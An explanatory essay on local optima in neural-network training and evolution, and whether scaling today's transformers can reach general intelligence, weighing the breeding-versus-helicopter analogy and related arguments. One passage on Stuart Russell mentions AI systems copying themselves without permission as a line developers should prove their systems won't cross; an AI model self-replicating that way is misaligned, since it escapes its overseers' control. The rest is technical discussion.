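# Local optima in gradient-based learning, and whether scaling current architectures reaches general intelligence

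## What is a local optimum, and in what senses could AI be stuck at one?

A local optimum is a point that no small change improves, although a better point exists elsewhere. The term comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity. It matters to artificial intelligence because nearly all of today's AI systems learn through a great many small improvements, and such a process can stop at a local optimum. Some critics think that AI as a whole is stuck in a similar way. They argue that larger versions of today's systems will never become generally intelligent, just as breeders could improve a bird forever without getting a helicopter.

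To judge that argument, we need to know what is stuck. It could be the internal settings of a single network, the best result that one way of building networks can deliver, or the research field that keeps building them that way. Telling these apart requires some technical background.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that stand for words or pixels, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for every word that might come next in a text. The multipliers are called weights, or parameters. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had 1.5 billion of them, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer.

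A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how they connect, and which operations each one performs. Engineers choose it before training starts, and training changes the weights but not the architecture. Almost every large language model uses an architecture called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network is doing. This is the loss. For a language model it is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Bereyhi, in *Applied Deep Learning*, a set of university course notes, puts the whole of training into one line:

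choose w to minimise R(w) = (1/I) · Σ L( f_h(x_i | w), y_i )

Here x_i is one of I training examples, y_i is the right answer to it, f_h is the network with architecture h and weights w, and L is the loss on that one example. R is the average loss over the training data. Training changes only w, while the architecture, data and loss function stay as people set them.

With billions of weights nobody can try out all the settings, so training goes by slope. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises when that weight goes up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope, computes the gradient again at the new position, and repeats:

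new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number. UBC's lecture notes *optimization* point out that the length of a step is the learning rate times the size of the gradient, not the learning rate alone. Steps therefore shrink as the gradient gets smaller, and where it is zero the rule changes nothing. The notes also explain that steps should be short because the gradient is a reliable guide only near the point where it was computed. This is also a weakness of the method, because the gradient at that point gives no information about what lies beyond the next rise.

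### One curve with two valleys

A single weight is enough to show the problem. Let the loss be

f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x

This curve has two valleys. One bottoms out near x = −1.04, where the loss is about −1.31, and the other near x = 0.96, where it is about −0.71. A hump between them peaks near x = 0.075. The bottom of the deeper valley is the global minimum, the lowest point on the curve, and the bottom of the shallower one is only a local minimum.

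The slope at any x is 4x³ − 4x + 0.3. At x = 0.5 the slope is −1.2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step leads to 0.62. The next steps lead to 0.74, 0.85 and 0.91, and the later steps get shorter until descent settles at 0.96, in the worse valley. At x = 0 the slope is +0.3, so a run starting there first moves left, to −0.03. After a slow start, it continues down the left side of the hump and settles at −1.04. Both runs used the same rule and the same curve, and they ended in different valleys only because their starting points were half a unit apart.

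Step size also affects where descent ends. Two steps at a learning rate of 0.6 carry x from 0.5 to 1.22 and then to −0.39, over the hump, and lowering the rate to 0.1 from there leads descent into the deeper valley. A large step can also lead to the worse valley. Mathigon, an online mathematics course, gives a similar curve on which a large first step jumps over the better valley and lands in the worse one. Ordinary training also has some randomness, because programs estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes this as a benefit, since the noise can knock weights out of a local minimum.

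The same ideas apply to maximization, because minimizing f is equivalent to maximizing −f. Changing the sign turns minima into maxima and descent into hill climbing. The word "optimum" covers both the peaks that writers on evolution describe and the valleys that writers on neural networks describe.

A model with one weight is a poor guide to one with billions, however. With so many directions available, a point where the slope is zero is often a saddle point, from which some directions still lead down. A newer chapter of the same textbook, *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, treats saddle points and uneven curvature as bigger influences on training than bad local minima.

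### Three ways of being stuck

The curve above illustrates the narrowest sense, which one can call "stuck weights". Training has stopped at x = 0.96, although the same weight has a better setting at x = −1.04. A different starting point or a larger step would have reached that setting without any change to the network's design.

A second kind of failure occurs when training works perfectly. Suppose the data are three points on the curve y = x², (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the architecture is a straight line through the origin, y = wx. The average squared error as a function of w is a single bowl, so gradient descent with a sensible learning rate reaches the bottom from any start. The bottom is at w ≈ 2.57, where the average squared error is about 1.81. Restarting, training longer or adding randomness can't reduce the error further, because no line through the origin fits these points better.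 Changing the architecture to y = wx² allows the error to fall to zero, at w = 1.

For AI, the ceiling is the best performance any available weights can achieve with a given architecture, body of data and training objective. This ceiling can be too low in two ways. The lowest achievable loss may still be too high, as with the line. Or the loss may be as low as people want but not quite measure the ability they wanted.

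In the remaining sense, the research field itself is stuck. Each point in the landscape is a whole method of building AI, and each small step is a refinement that a laboratory can try this year. The field may keep refining one family of methods because each refinement improves results, while a better family exists that no series of such improvements would reach. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, presents the history of current systems as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning (about 2010) and the transformer (2017) to models that work through a problem in writing before they answer (2024). On that picture, the useful question is how far back researchers must go before starting a new branch. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would keep deep learning but leave the language-model branch. The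 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else, and in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste* he asks how much the field lost because the mainstream took so long to see the need for new ideas.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence about one of these problems as evidence about another. If experiments found that large networks hardly ever settle in bad valleys, that would rule out stuck weights as a major problem but leave the method's ceiling unchanged. A straight-line fit has a ceiling even though its training never meets a bad valley. A single run that gets stuck shows very little about the method, because the next run may not get stuck. Steady gains from larger models are evidence that the ceiling is still some way off, but they cannot rule out a better family of methods, which might reach the same performance with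 a thousandth of the data.

Funding for the alternatives has to be interpreted with the same care. The publication Transformer reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which bets on systems that learn by trial and error without human data, have each raised over $1 billion. So the field is pursuing more than one approach, but investors don't know any better than anyone else whether the dominant one is a poor local optimum.

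### What "current methods" covers in 2026

A ceiling applies to a particular method, so a claim about one is only as clear as its description of the method. "Large language model" once meant a transformer trained only to predict the next word across a large part of the internet. Developers still begin with this stage, called pretraining, but then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The rewards at first came mostly from human ratings, but increasingly they come from automatic checks on tasks with a definite right answer, such as writing computer programs and mathematical proofs. *Transformer* credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The weights no longer change after training, but the model in use can spend extra computation on a problem, search the web,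 run programs and operate other software.

"Current methods" means a transformer pretrained on a large dataset, further trained by reinforcement learning, and given extra computation and tools when people use it. Because such a system is more than a larger text predictor, an argument that text prediction has a ceiling does not automatically apply to it.

This is partly because changing the objective changes the landscape. If the term 0.3x in the example above becomes 1.6x, the shallower valley disappears, and a weight that had settled at 0.96 is now on a slope that leads down to about −1.16. Reinforcement learning makes a comparable change when it replaces the likelihood of human text with the share of tasks solved as the objective. It is less clear how far this helps a real model escape a local optimum. Transformer also reports that most of what models know still comes from pretraining,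 and that the later stage refines how they reason over that knowledge rather than teaching them about the world from scratch.

The software around the weights also matters a lot. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software that the testers use for every company's models, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A ceiling estimated from the first set-up would have been far too low for the second.

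Given all this, the word "just" leaves a lot open in LeCun's best-known sentence on the subject, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might scale up to general intelligence with some innovation, and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. He and LeCun disagree less than the slogans suggest, and part of their disagreement is about when an improvement to the old method counts as a new one.

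### How high the bar stands

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Definitions differ on how much counts as "nearly all". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper argues that the same system can pass under one definition and fail under another. AGI Society observes that when the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived or was arriving, neither named a definition or a test.

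The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, proposed a lenient standard in a comment for *Nature* in February 2026. It requires breadth across many domains and solid performance in each, at the level one would accept from an individual human. It does not require perfection, a body, or learning as quickly as a child does. Johnson reports in an account for the University of California that the four conclude current language models already meet this standard. The reaction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, was mixed. Tim Maudlin objected there that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being at all intelligent, so good output alone cannot settle the matter. His objection is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it has less force against a question about what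 work machines will be able to do.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human ability into ten areas, following work in psychology, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Only 100% counts as general intelligence under this definition, so a model that was flawless in the other nine areas would stop at 90%. If there is a ceiling, memory is a natural place to look for it.

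The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May of that year, uses by far the strictest definition of the three. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and gave 2050 as the year if that happens. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave the same probability and 2047 as the year.

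Whether current methods can be "stuck short of general intelligence" depends heavily on which standard of general intelligence is used. By the standard of Chen and his co-authors, current methods have already reached it. By the Institute's standard, a system could match the best lawyers, engineers and accountants and still fall short because it lacked skill in one remaining desk job, or because it cost six times as much as they do.

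## What does the comparison between breeding animals and designing a helicopter claim?

Suppose a breeder wants a flying machine and starts with a pigeon. The chicks in each generation differ slightly in wing length, muscle and bone, and the breeder breeds the most promising ones. Over enough generations this can produce a larger or faster pigeon, or one that glides further, but not a helicopter. Every bird along the way has to hatch, feed itself and breed. Its parts also have to grow together from an egg, and a wing that spun freely on a shaft would tear the blood vessels and nerves that keep it alive, which is one reason animals have no wheels.

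A helicopter designer can start from scratch and work on parts that don't fly on their own, while a pigeon breeder needs living birds at every step. The designer can make a rotor, a shaft and an engine separately and leave them on a bench for a year. The Wright brothers flew kites and measured small wings in a wind tunnel before they put an engine in a full-sized machine. Designers can also borrow from unrelated machines, whereas breeders can only cross closely related animals. Petrol engines, for example, were already driving cars when people first put them into aircraft.

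The comparison treats several different limits as one. The breeder may understand flight as well as the designer does, and she can breed from poor fliers for a while if she expects their descendants to fly well, but she can only choose among variations that turn up in living birds. Natural selection has that limit too, and it also can't plan ahead. Gradient descent can't plan ahead either, but a network with terrible weights doesn't die, so training can continue from there.

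### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. A search by small improvements reaches only the designs that a chain of improvements connects to its starting point.
2. No such chain leads from today's neural networks to a generally intelligent system.
3. Therefore, scaling today's networks will not produce general intelligence.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes local search as picking a candidate at random, trying small tweaks until one performs better, and repeating the process from there. To put it exactly, let x₀ be the starting design, N(x) the small variations available from a design x, and f(x) its score. The search can reach a design x only if there is a sequence

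x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = x, with each xₖ₊₁ in N(xₖ) and f(xₖ₊₁) > f(xₖ)

Premise 2 amounts to the claim that no such sequence reaches a generally intelligent system. Which designs a sequence can reach depends on the starting point, which variations count as small steps, and what counts as an improvement, so changing any of these can make new designs reachable.

Premise 2 is the one that needs evidence. Consider a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time and every step must be a real word. The player can get from "cold" to "warm" by way of "cord", "card" and "ward", although the two words have no letter in the same place. But the player can't get anywhere from "aloof", because no common English word differs from it by one letter. The player can't work out either fact from the rules alone and has to check a dictionary. Similarly, knowing that gradient descent takes small steps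 and that today's systems look different from a general intelligence isn't enough to determine whether a path to general intelligence exists.

The comparison also depends on what the pigeon stands for. If it is a single network in training, the breeder is gradient descent. But a laboratory that builds a larger model normally starts it from fresh random weights, so it isn't breeding from the smaller one. If the pigeon is the whole current method and the breeders are the laboratories, premise 1 is false of them, because researchers are designers who can start again whenever they like, even if most have preferred to refine what they have.

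The remaining interpretation is that even the best-trained large transformers would fall short of general intelligence. This fits the word "scaling" best, but it has little to do with local optima, as with the limit on how well a straight line can fit a curve. Under this interpretation, the argument depends entirely on premise 2, without needing premise 1.

Prominent researchers hold something like premise 2. Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now back to research, "just with big computers". Sutskever did much to make scaling popular, so his judgment about where the next gains will come from deserves some weight, but it doesn't identify a point at which the scaling path ends.

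### Is short-sighted training enough to prove it?

Some proponents try to support premise 2 by pointing to how training works. They call gradient descent myopic because it has no built-in way to look for the best point overall. It also has no way to make a network worse for a while so that it ends up better. Engineers compensate with learning-rate schedules, normalisation (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers) and many other adjustments. Proponents see these as substitutes for the missing global search and expect larger networks to need more of them for less benefit.

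They find the same weakness in evolution. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down into the chest and back up the neck, because evolution could lengthen the existing route but not replace it. Vertebrate eyes have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, a flaw that octopus and squid eyes don't have.

These are good examples of evolution getting stuck short of the best design, but the giraffe's voice box still works and vertebrates see very well. The complaint that larger models need ten or a hundred times the computation for a marginal gain has a similar weakness, because it concerns how much computation progress takes, not whether progress can continue. When critics ask why larger networks keep improving, proponents answer that training finds solutions that are good enough but not the best. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the short-sightedness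 of training whether "good enough" extends to general intelligence.

I would not matter for this purpose whether the missing search sits inside the network or in the hands of its engineers.

 The breeder is outside the pigeon too, and her choices still count as part of the breeding.

The myopia argument is testable. If it is right, performance should flatten despite more computation, each gain should take more engineering tricks than the last, and large training runs should get stuck more often than small ones.

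### Hovering without a rotor

The helicopter example seems convincing partly because its goal is a particular machine rather than an ability. Small changes to a living animal won't produce a rotor on a shaft, but evolution has produced hovering more than once, including in hummingbirds and dragonflies. General intelligence is an ability, so even if a critic shows that networks will never work the way brains do, networks could still learn to do what brains do.

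In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo turns this into a test for arguments that powerful AI is far off because brains have some property X that AI lacks. He replies that the critic must also show that powerful AI needs X, and that developers won't find X soon after their networks match the brain in size and training time. Powerful AI may not need X, just as aeroplanes never needed to flap or to match the energy efficiency of birds.

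Kokotajlo also sketches the kind of argument that would pass the test, based on how much data a learner needs. Networks learn more from each example as they grow. But if this trend would still leave much larger networks well behind people, and work such as running a company doesn't provide enough examples for a slow learner, then size alone would not be enough. He made up these claims for illustration and suspects that some of them are false.

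A defender of the helicopter comparison can answer that the degree of an ability matters too. No hummingbird can lift a person, and there is a physical reason for this. The least power that a hovering animal or machine needs is roughly

P = W^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

where W is its weight, ρ the density of the air, and A the area that its wings or rotor sweep. Doubling a hummingbird's length while keeping its shape multiplies its weight by eight and the swept area by four. The power it needs then rises by a factor of about 11.3, or 1.4 for each kilogram. Enlarging a 5-gram hummingbird to 80 kilograms would raise the power needed per kilogram about fivefold. Muscle in large animals doesn't supply that extra power, so birds that hover for long are small. Helicopters obey the same formula, but they have engines and very large rotors.

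So a design can have a limit that gets worse with size, as the hummingbird's does. We know this because we can name the quantity that runs short and calculate how the shortage grows. To show that neural networks have a limit, a critic would need a comparable account of some ability that general intelligence requires, and the breeding story doesn't supply one.

### Evolution produced the helicopter's designer

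The best counter-example is the helicopter's human designer. Natural selection worked by small, blind steps on animals that had to survive at every stage. It never turned a wing into a rotor, but it reached the helicopter indirectly by producing humans, whose brains could design one.

This refutes any general claim that blind, small-step search can't produce general intelligence. It also undermines the claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that natural selection worked without any understanding, and that gradient descent likewise lets developers build something without understanding it.

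Kokotajlo notes that sufficiently powerful research and development tools could transform the world without being generally intelligent. If such tools helped people find a better method for building AI, the current method would have led to general intelligence indirectly, without itself producing a generally intelligent system.

Defenders have two good answers. One is that evolution took an enormous amount of time. Kokotajlo attributes this answer to an imaginary sceptic, who says evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals and that AI developers might have to repeat a search of that kind. But Kokotajlo thinks engineers can search much more efficiently than evolution did, copy ideas from biology, and make the problem easier with larger networks. These advantages make a shorter search plausible, but we can't infer from them how much shorter it would be.

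The other answer is that one success doesn't show that every starting point has a path. Evolution started from particular animals in particular surroundings, and today's networks start from random numbers and human text. We should also expect to find a success in our own past, however unlikely it was, because only intelligent creatures can ask the question. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a related page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a second run of evolution from about the jellyfish stage would almost certainly turn out differently. But it is about values such as love and friendship, and creatures without those values could still be good engineers. Crows and octopuses are also some evidence that intelligence wasn't pure luck. Their ancestors split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, and both can solve new problems and use tools, although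 neither can build anything close to a helicopter.

The human case therefore makes premise 2 harder to believe as a general principle. It leaves open whether the premise is true of transformers.

### Other arguments from flight

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the closest argument to the helicopter one in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares AI research since 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects today's AI to change the world as aircraft did, and to improve as much as aircraft have since 1910. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better wings won't get anyone there, because the journey needs rockets, which work on different principles. He calls this a more detailed version of the old story that building longer ladders won't get us to the Moon.

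Brooks's aircraft comparison is better than the helicopter one in one respect, because it allows for a method that makes great progress and still falls short. But aircraft can't reach the Moon because wings need air and there is none on the way, and Brooks doesn't identify a comparable obstacle for neural networks. He also stresses that nobody knows what human-level intelligence will require, which makes it hard to be sure that current methods can't provide it. He admits that he held the belief first and looked for the analogy afterwards. A reader commenting on his post objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while there may be many useful partial minds between today's AI and human minds. If each of those were a small improvement on the last, they would form the kind of chain that, according to premise 2, doesn't exist.

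Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue the other way. He guessed that engines with too little power for their weight had delayed flight, then had a research assistant collect figures for historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but that engines determined the decade in which it happened. Network size and training length might play the same part in AI as engines did in flight.

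He claims that with more power to spare, more designs work, so people need less ingenuity to find one. This weakens the contrast between scaling and redesign, since scaling can make redesign easier. He doesn't claim that making a bad design bigger will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. Unlike Brooks, he made a guess that the figures could have contradicted. But flight is a single case, his engine data are incomplete, and he calls the evidence weak.

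Brooks and Kokotajlo can draw opposite lessons from the history of aviation because Kokotajlo asks when people would get off the ground, while Brooks asks when they would reach the Moon. We can't tell from that history which of these goals general intelligence resembles.

Alexey Guzey's satire *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* is about the standards people use to judge machines. It treats birds as the only "general flight" machines and mocks aeroplanes for failing to match them. No plane can throw a goat off a cliff and eat it, as an eagle can, or push a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can. These limits are real, but they would have been a terrible reason to expect little from aviation. The satire is an effective reply to people who dismiss AI by listing things that only humans do. It doesn't show that AI will acquire those abilities, since aeroplanes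 never acquired the eagle's, and someone who defines general intelligence as the full range of human abilities can accept the whole argument.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells a story that sounds like the breeding argument but has a different purpose. In the version he told safety researchers in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), the aviation industry gives up on machines and breeds ever larger birds, until they have wingspans of 150 or 200 feet and can carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders then successfully lobby to have the rules removed.

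In this story, the birds grow large enough and fly, but nobody can say with confidence what they will do, because nobody designed them. Russell wants developers to prove before release that their systems won't cross certain lines, such as copying themselves without permission. He made the same demand in September 2026 in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, where he said that nobody may put passengers in an aeroplane until it meets the safety requirements. Citing the giant birds as evidence that current methods can't reach general intelligence misreads the story, because the breeding succeeds.

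Russell has doubts about that too, but he argues for them separately. In the 2024 talk he mentions that Peter Norvig, his co-author on a standard AI textbook, thinks the field already has the basic template for general intelligence, as the Wright brothers had the template for the aeroplane. But Russell thinks many basic concepts are still missing and that large language models may be a detour. In February 2026 he told Sinha, in *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, that he saw about a 75% chance of the present effort failing because of current technical limitations. He finds the possibility that developers overcome those limitations even more frightening.

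## Does evolution get stuck on local peaks, and does gradient descent share its limits?

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as movement across a fitness landscape. Each point on the landscape is a possible genotype, an organism's full set of genes, and its height is the organism's reproductive success. Genotypes that differ by a single mutation are neighbours. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill, because organisms with a slightly better variant leave more offspring. A population on a local peak has no fitter neighbouring genotype to move to.

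To get from one peak to a higher one, a population usually has to pass through worse genotypes, and selection works against that. Suppose a mutation lowers reproductive success by a fraction s, in a population of N organisms that each carry one copy of the gene. The chance that a single mutant's descendants eventually take over the whole population is roughly

P = (e^(2s) − 1) / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has about a 4 in 100 billion chance of spreading to every member of a population of 1,000. In a population of 20, the chance is about 4%, almost as high as the 5% chance for a mutation that has no effect on fitness. Small populations change largely by luck, which biologists call genetic drift.

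Wright thought drift could help a species escape a local peak. If the species splits into small groups, one of them may drift across a valley, climb a higher peak by selection, and then spread. Biologists still disagree about how often this happens. Very large populations can also cross a valley if a cell with one mutation picks up a second before the first dies out, but this mostly helps when the valley is only a mutation or two wide.

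### Five mutations in 120 orders

In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues measured a small part of a real fitness landscape. They studied a bacterial gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in this gene together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the drug cefotaxime. The mutations can arise one at a time in 5! = 120 different orders. The team worked out the resistance of all 32 combinations of mutations and found that it rises at every step in only 18 of these orders. In the other 102, at least one step leaves resistance unchanged or lowers it.

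This happens because a mutation's effect depends on which others are already present. Biologists call it sign epistasis when the same mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another. *Designing Antibiotic Cycling Strategies by Determining and Understanding Local Adaptive Landscapes* reports more examples in two other variants of the enzyme. Each variant differs from its ancestor by four mutations, and the researchers tested every combination of those mutations against 15 antibiotics.

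Whichever helpful mutation turns up first tends to spread, and resistance keeps rising as long as another helpful mutation is available. Because bacteria don't pick an order at random, the 18 open routes out of 120 don't mean that evolution has an 18 in 120 chance of reaching high resistance. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy, 2009) discusses a larger set of 18 billion orders, including those in which bacteria lose a mutation and regain it later. Resistance rises all the way in just 27 of them, nine more than before. Roy also found that the number of open routes grows if bacteria can make neutral changes, which leave resistance as it was.

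The same enzyme gives an example of an actual peak. According to *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance*, the ancestral form, TEM-1, can tolerate changes at more than 200 positions, but mutation experiments found no variant better at breaking down natural penicillins. For those drugs, TEM-1 seems to be about as good as small changes can make it. But it breaks down cefotaxime poorly and has plenty of room to improve, so the introduction of this new drug turned a peak into a slope without any change to the gene.

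### Why animals have no wheels

The wheel is the usual example of a design that evolution could not reach. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that it may be obvious to an engineer but out of evolution's reach, because it lies across a deep valley of less fit forms. A wheel needs a gap between the turning part and the fixed part, a bearing that can take the load, and something to drive it. Muscles can't drive it directly, because they attach to the parts on both sides of a joint. An animal with half an axle would have a stiff lump that couldn't roll and got in the way of walking, so selection would remove it before the other half appeared.

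But the valley may not be the whole explanation. Wheels work badly on soft or broken ground, and people in parts of the Middle East abandoned carts for centuries and used camels instead. If wheels would do an animal little good, their absence doesn't show that evolution got stuck.

Rotating parts have evolved where conditions were different. Many bacteria swim with a flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped tail that a motor in the cell membrane turns continuously. A bacterium is small enough to do without blood vessels and nerves, which would twist if they crossed a rotating joint. Another rotating machine, ATP synthase, helps store energy in the cells of every known organism. Some clams and snails have a freely turning rod in the gut, which winds up strings of mucus and food.

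The flagellum also shows how a search by small improvements can reach a design that would be useless half-built. Its motor may have evolved from a structure that bacteria used to inject toxins into other cells. If so, the early stages were useful for something else, and evolution never had to pass through a useless partial propeller. To show that such a search can't reach a design, one therefore has to rule out routes through other uses, as well as building it piece by piece for its final use.

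### Level ground and endless climbs

Wright's landscape is easy to picture because it has only two horizontal dimensions. But a gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours, since each letter can change into three others. Some of those neighbours may be as good as the original.

The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner has studied how far a population can move through such equally fit neighbours. He and João Rodrigues simulated cells whose genotype was the set of chemical reactions they could carry out. Cells that could live on the same foods often differed in most of their reactions, yet a series of single changes could turn one into another without any loss of ability on the way. The neighbours of one cell also had different new abilities from the neighbours of another. A population can therefore drift across level ground until it comes next to a better genotype that it couldn't have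 reached before. What looks like an isolated peak in two dimensions may be part of a long ridge. However, these simulations make level ground easier to find than it is in nature, because they count all cells that can grow on a food as equally fit, whereas a real cell that grew 1% more slowly would lose out.

In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist and biologist, proved that some landscapes present a different obstacle: the way up is so long that a population would not reach even a local peak in any realistic time. With n genes that each come in two versions, there are 2^n genotypes, and a rising path can pass through a huge number of them. If the path's length doubled with every two genes added, 100 genes would give about 10^15 steps, which is more than the number of hours since life began. Kaznatcheev's proof is complete for some simple kinds of selection, but for evolution in general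 it depends on an unproven conjecture that most computer scientists believe. He showed that such landscapes can exist, but how common they are in nature is an open question.

A population on one of these paths may improve very slowly, but it isn't stuck, because a better neighbour is always available. Slow progress is therefore not evidence of a peak. Richard Lenski's laboratory has been growing the same lines of *E. coli* since 1988, and after 50,000 generations their fitness was still rising, though much more slowly than at first. Similarly, a slowly falling loss is not evidence that a neural network is stuck at a local optimum.

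### Turning random mutations into a slope

Breeding and gradient descent both work by small steps, but they choose the direction of each step differently. A breeder learns which animals did well but not how each gene should change, whereas gradient descent starts each step with a slope for every weight.

Evolution strategies, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s, lie somewhere in between. The modern version makes random changes to a network's weights, tests each altered network, and combines the changes according to how well they did. The result is an estimate of the gradient:

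ĝ = (1 / (Nσ)) · Σ R(θ + σε_i) ε_i

Here θ is the current list of weights and R is the reward, the score to maximize. N is the number of altered copies, called offspring. Each ε_i is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the changes. When σ is small, R(θ + σε) is close to R(θ) + σ(g · ε), where g is the true gradient. Multiplying by ε and averaging over many random draws cancels everything except g.

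For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the reward rises by 3 units for each small step up in the first and by 1 unit for each small step up in the second. Four offspring try the combinations up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down, and their rewards change by 4, 2, −2 and −4. To estimate the slope for each weight, we multiply each offspring's reward change by the direction in which it moved that weight (+1 for up, −1 for down) and take the average. This gives (4 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 3 for the first weight and (4 − 2 − 2 + 4)/4 = 1 for the second. These are the true slopes, although nobody calculated them directly. A breeder who kept only the best offspring would have moved both weights by the same amount.

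Four offspring cover every combination of two weights, but no practical number of offspring can cover every combination of billions of weights. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error in the estimated gradient for a block of weights with m rows and n columns, assuming that the reward has a constant slope and the program tests each random direction both forwards and backwards. The average squared error is (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient, where N is now the number of directions. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and 30 directions, the factor is about 560,000. To bring it down to 1, the program would need to test nearly 17 million directions per step. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of angles. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to a right angle to the useful one.

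Backpropagation, the standard way of computing a gradient, works backwards from the loss through the layers of the network and needs no random trials. In a tiny network that computes h = w₁x and then an output o = w₂h, the program first computes how the loss changes with o. It multiplies that number by h to get the slope for w₂, and by w₂x to get the slope for w₁. In a deep network, each layer reuses the result from the layer after it. One backward pass therefore gives the slope for every weight. It takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards, and that ratio stays about the same as networks grow.

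This large difference in efficiency doesn't make gradient descent any less local. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that for very small mutations, a suitable process of random mutation and selection is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many runs removes the noise, and the two then follow the same course. Simulations showed a similar match for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

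Larger mutations make the two methods less alike, which can favour evolution. An evolution strategy tests points some distance from the current weights, so it responds to the average slope of the surrounding area, and a narrow dip or bump may not affect it much. Gradient descent can get caught in such a dip.

### Breeding a language model

Most researchers assumed that evolution strategies would be too noisy to work on large language models. Earlier experiments had used 10,000 or more offspring per step on networks with a few million weights or fewer. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried the method on models with up to 8 billion weights, using just 30 offspring per step.

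They started from seven ready-made models of the Qwen and Llama families. At each step their program made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to every weight in each copy, and gave all the copies the same problems. It then scored each copy by how far its reward lay above or below the average, in standard deviations, and moved the original model's weights by

Δθ = (α/N) · Σ Z_i ε_i

where Z_i is the score and α sets the length of the step. The copies always gave the answer they rated most likely, so differences in reward came from the weights and not from chance in choosing words.

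The main test compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning methods. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. All methods had the same number of practice attempts. Averaged over the seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, against 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Qwen's 7-billion-weight model went from 31.2% to 66.8% with evolution strategies, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 55.1%. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, hardly improved with reinforcement learning but reached 14.4% with evolution strategies.

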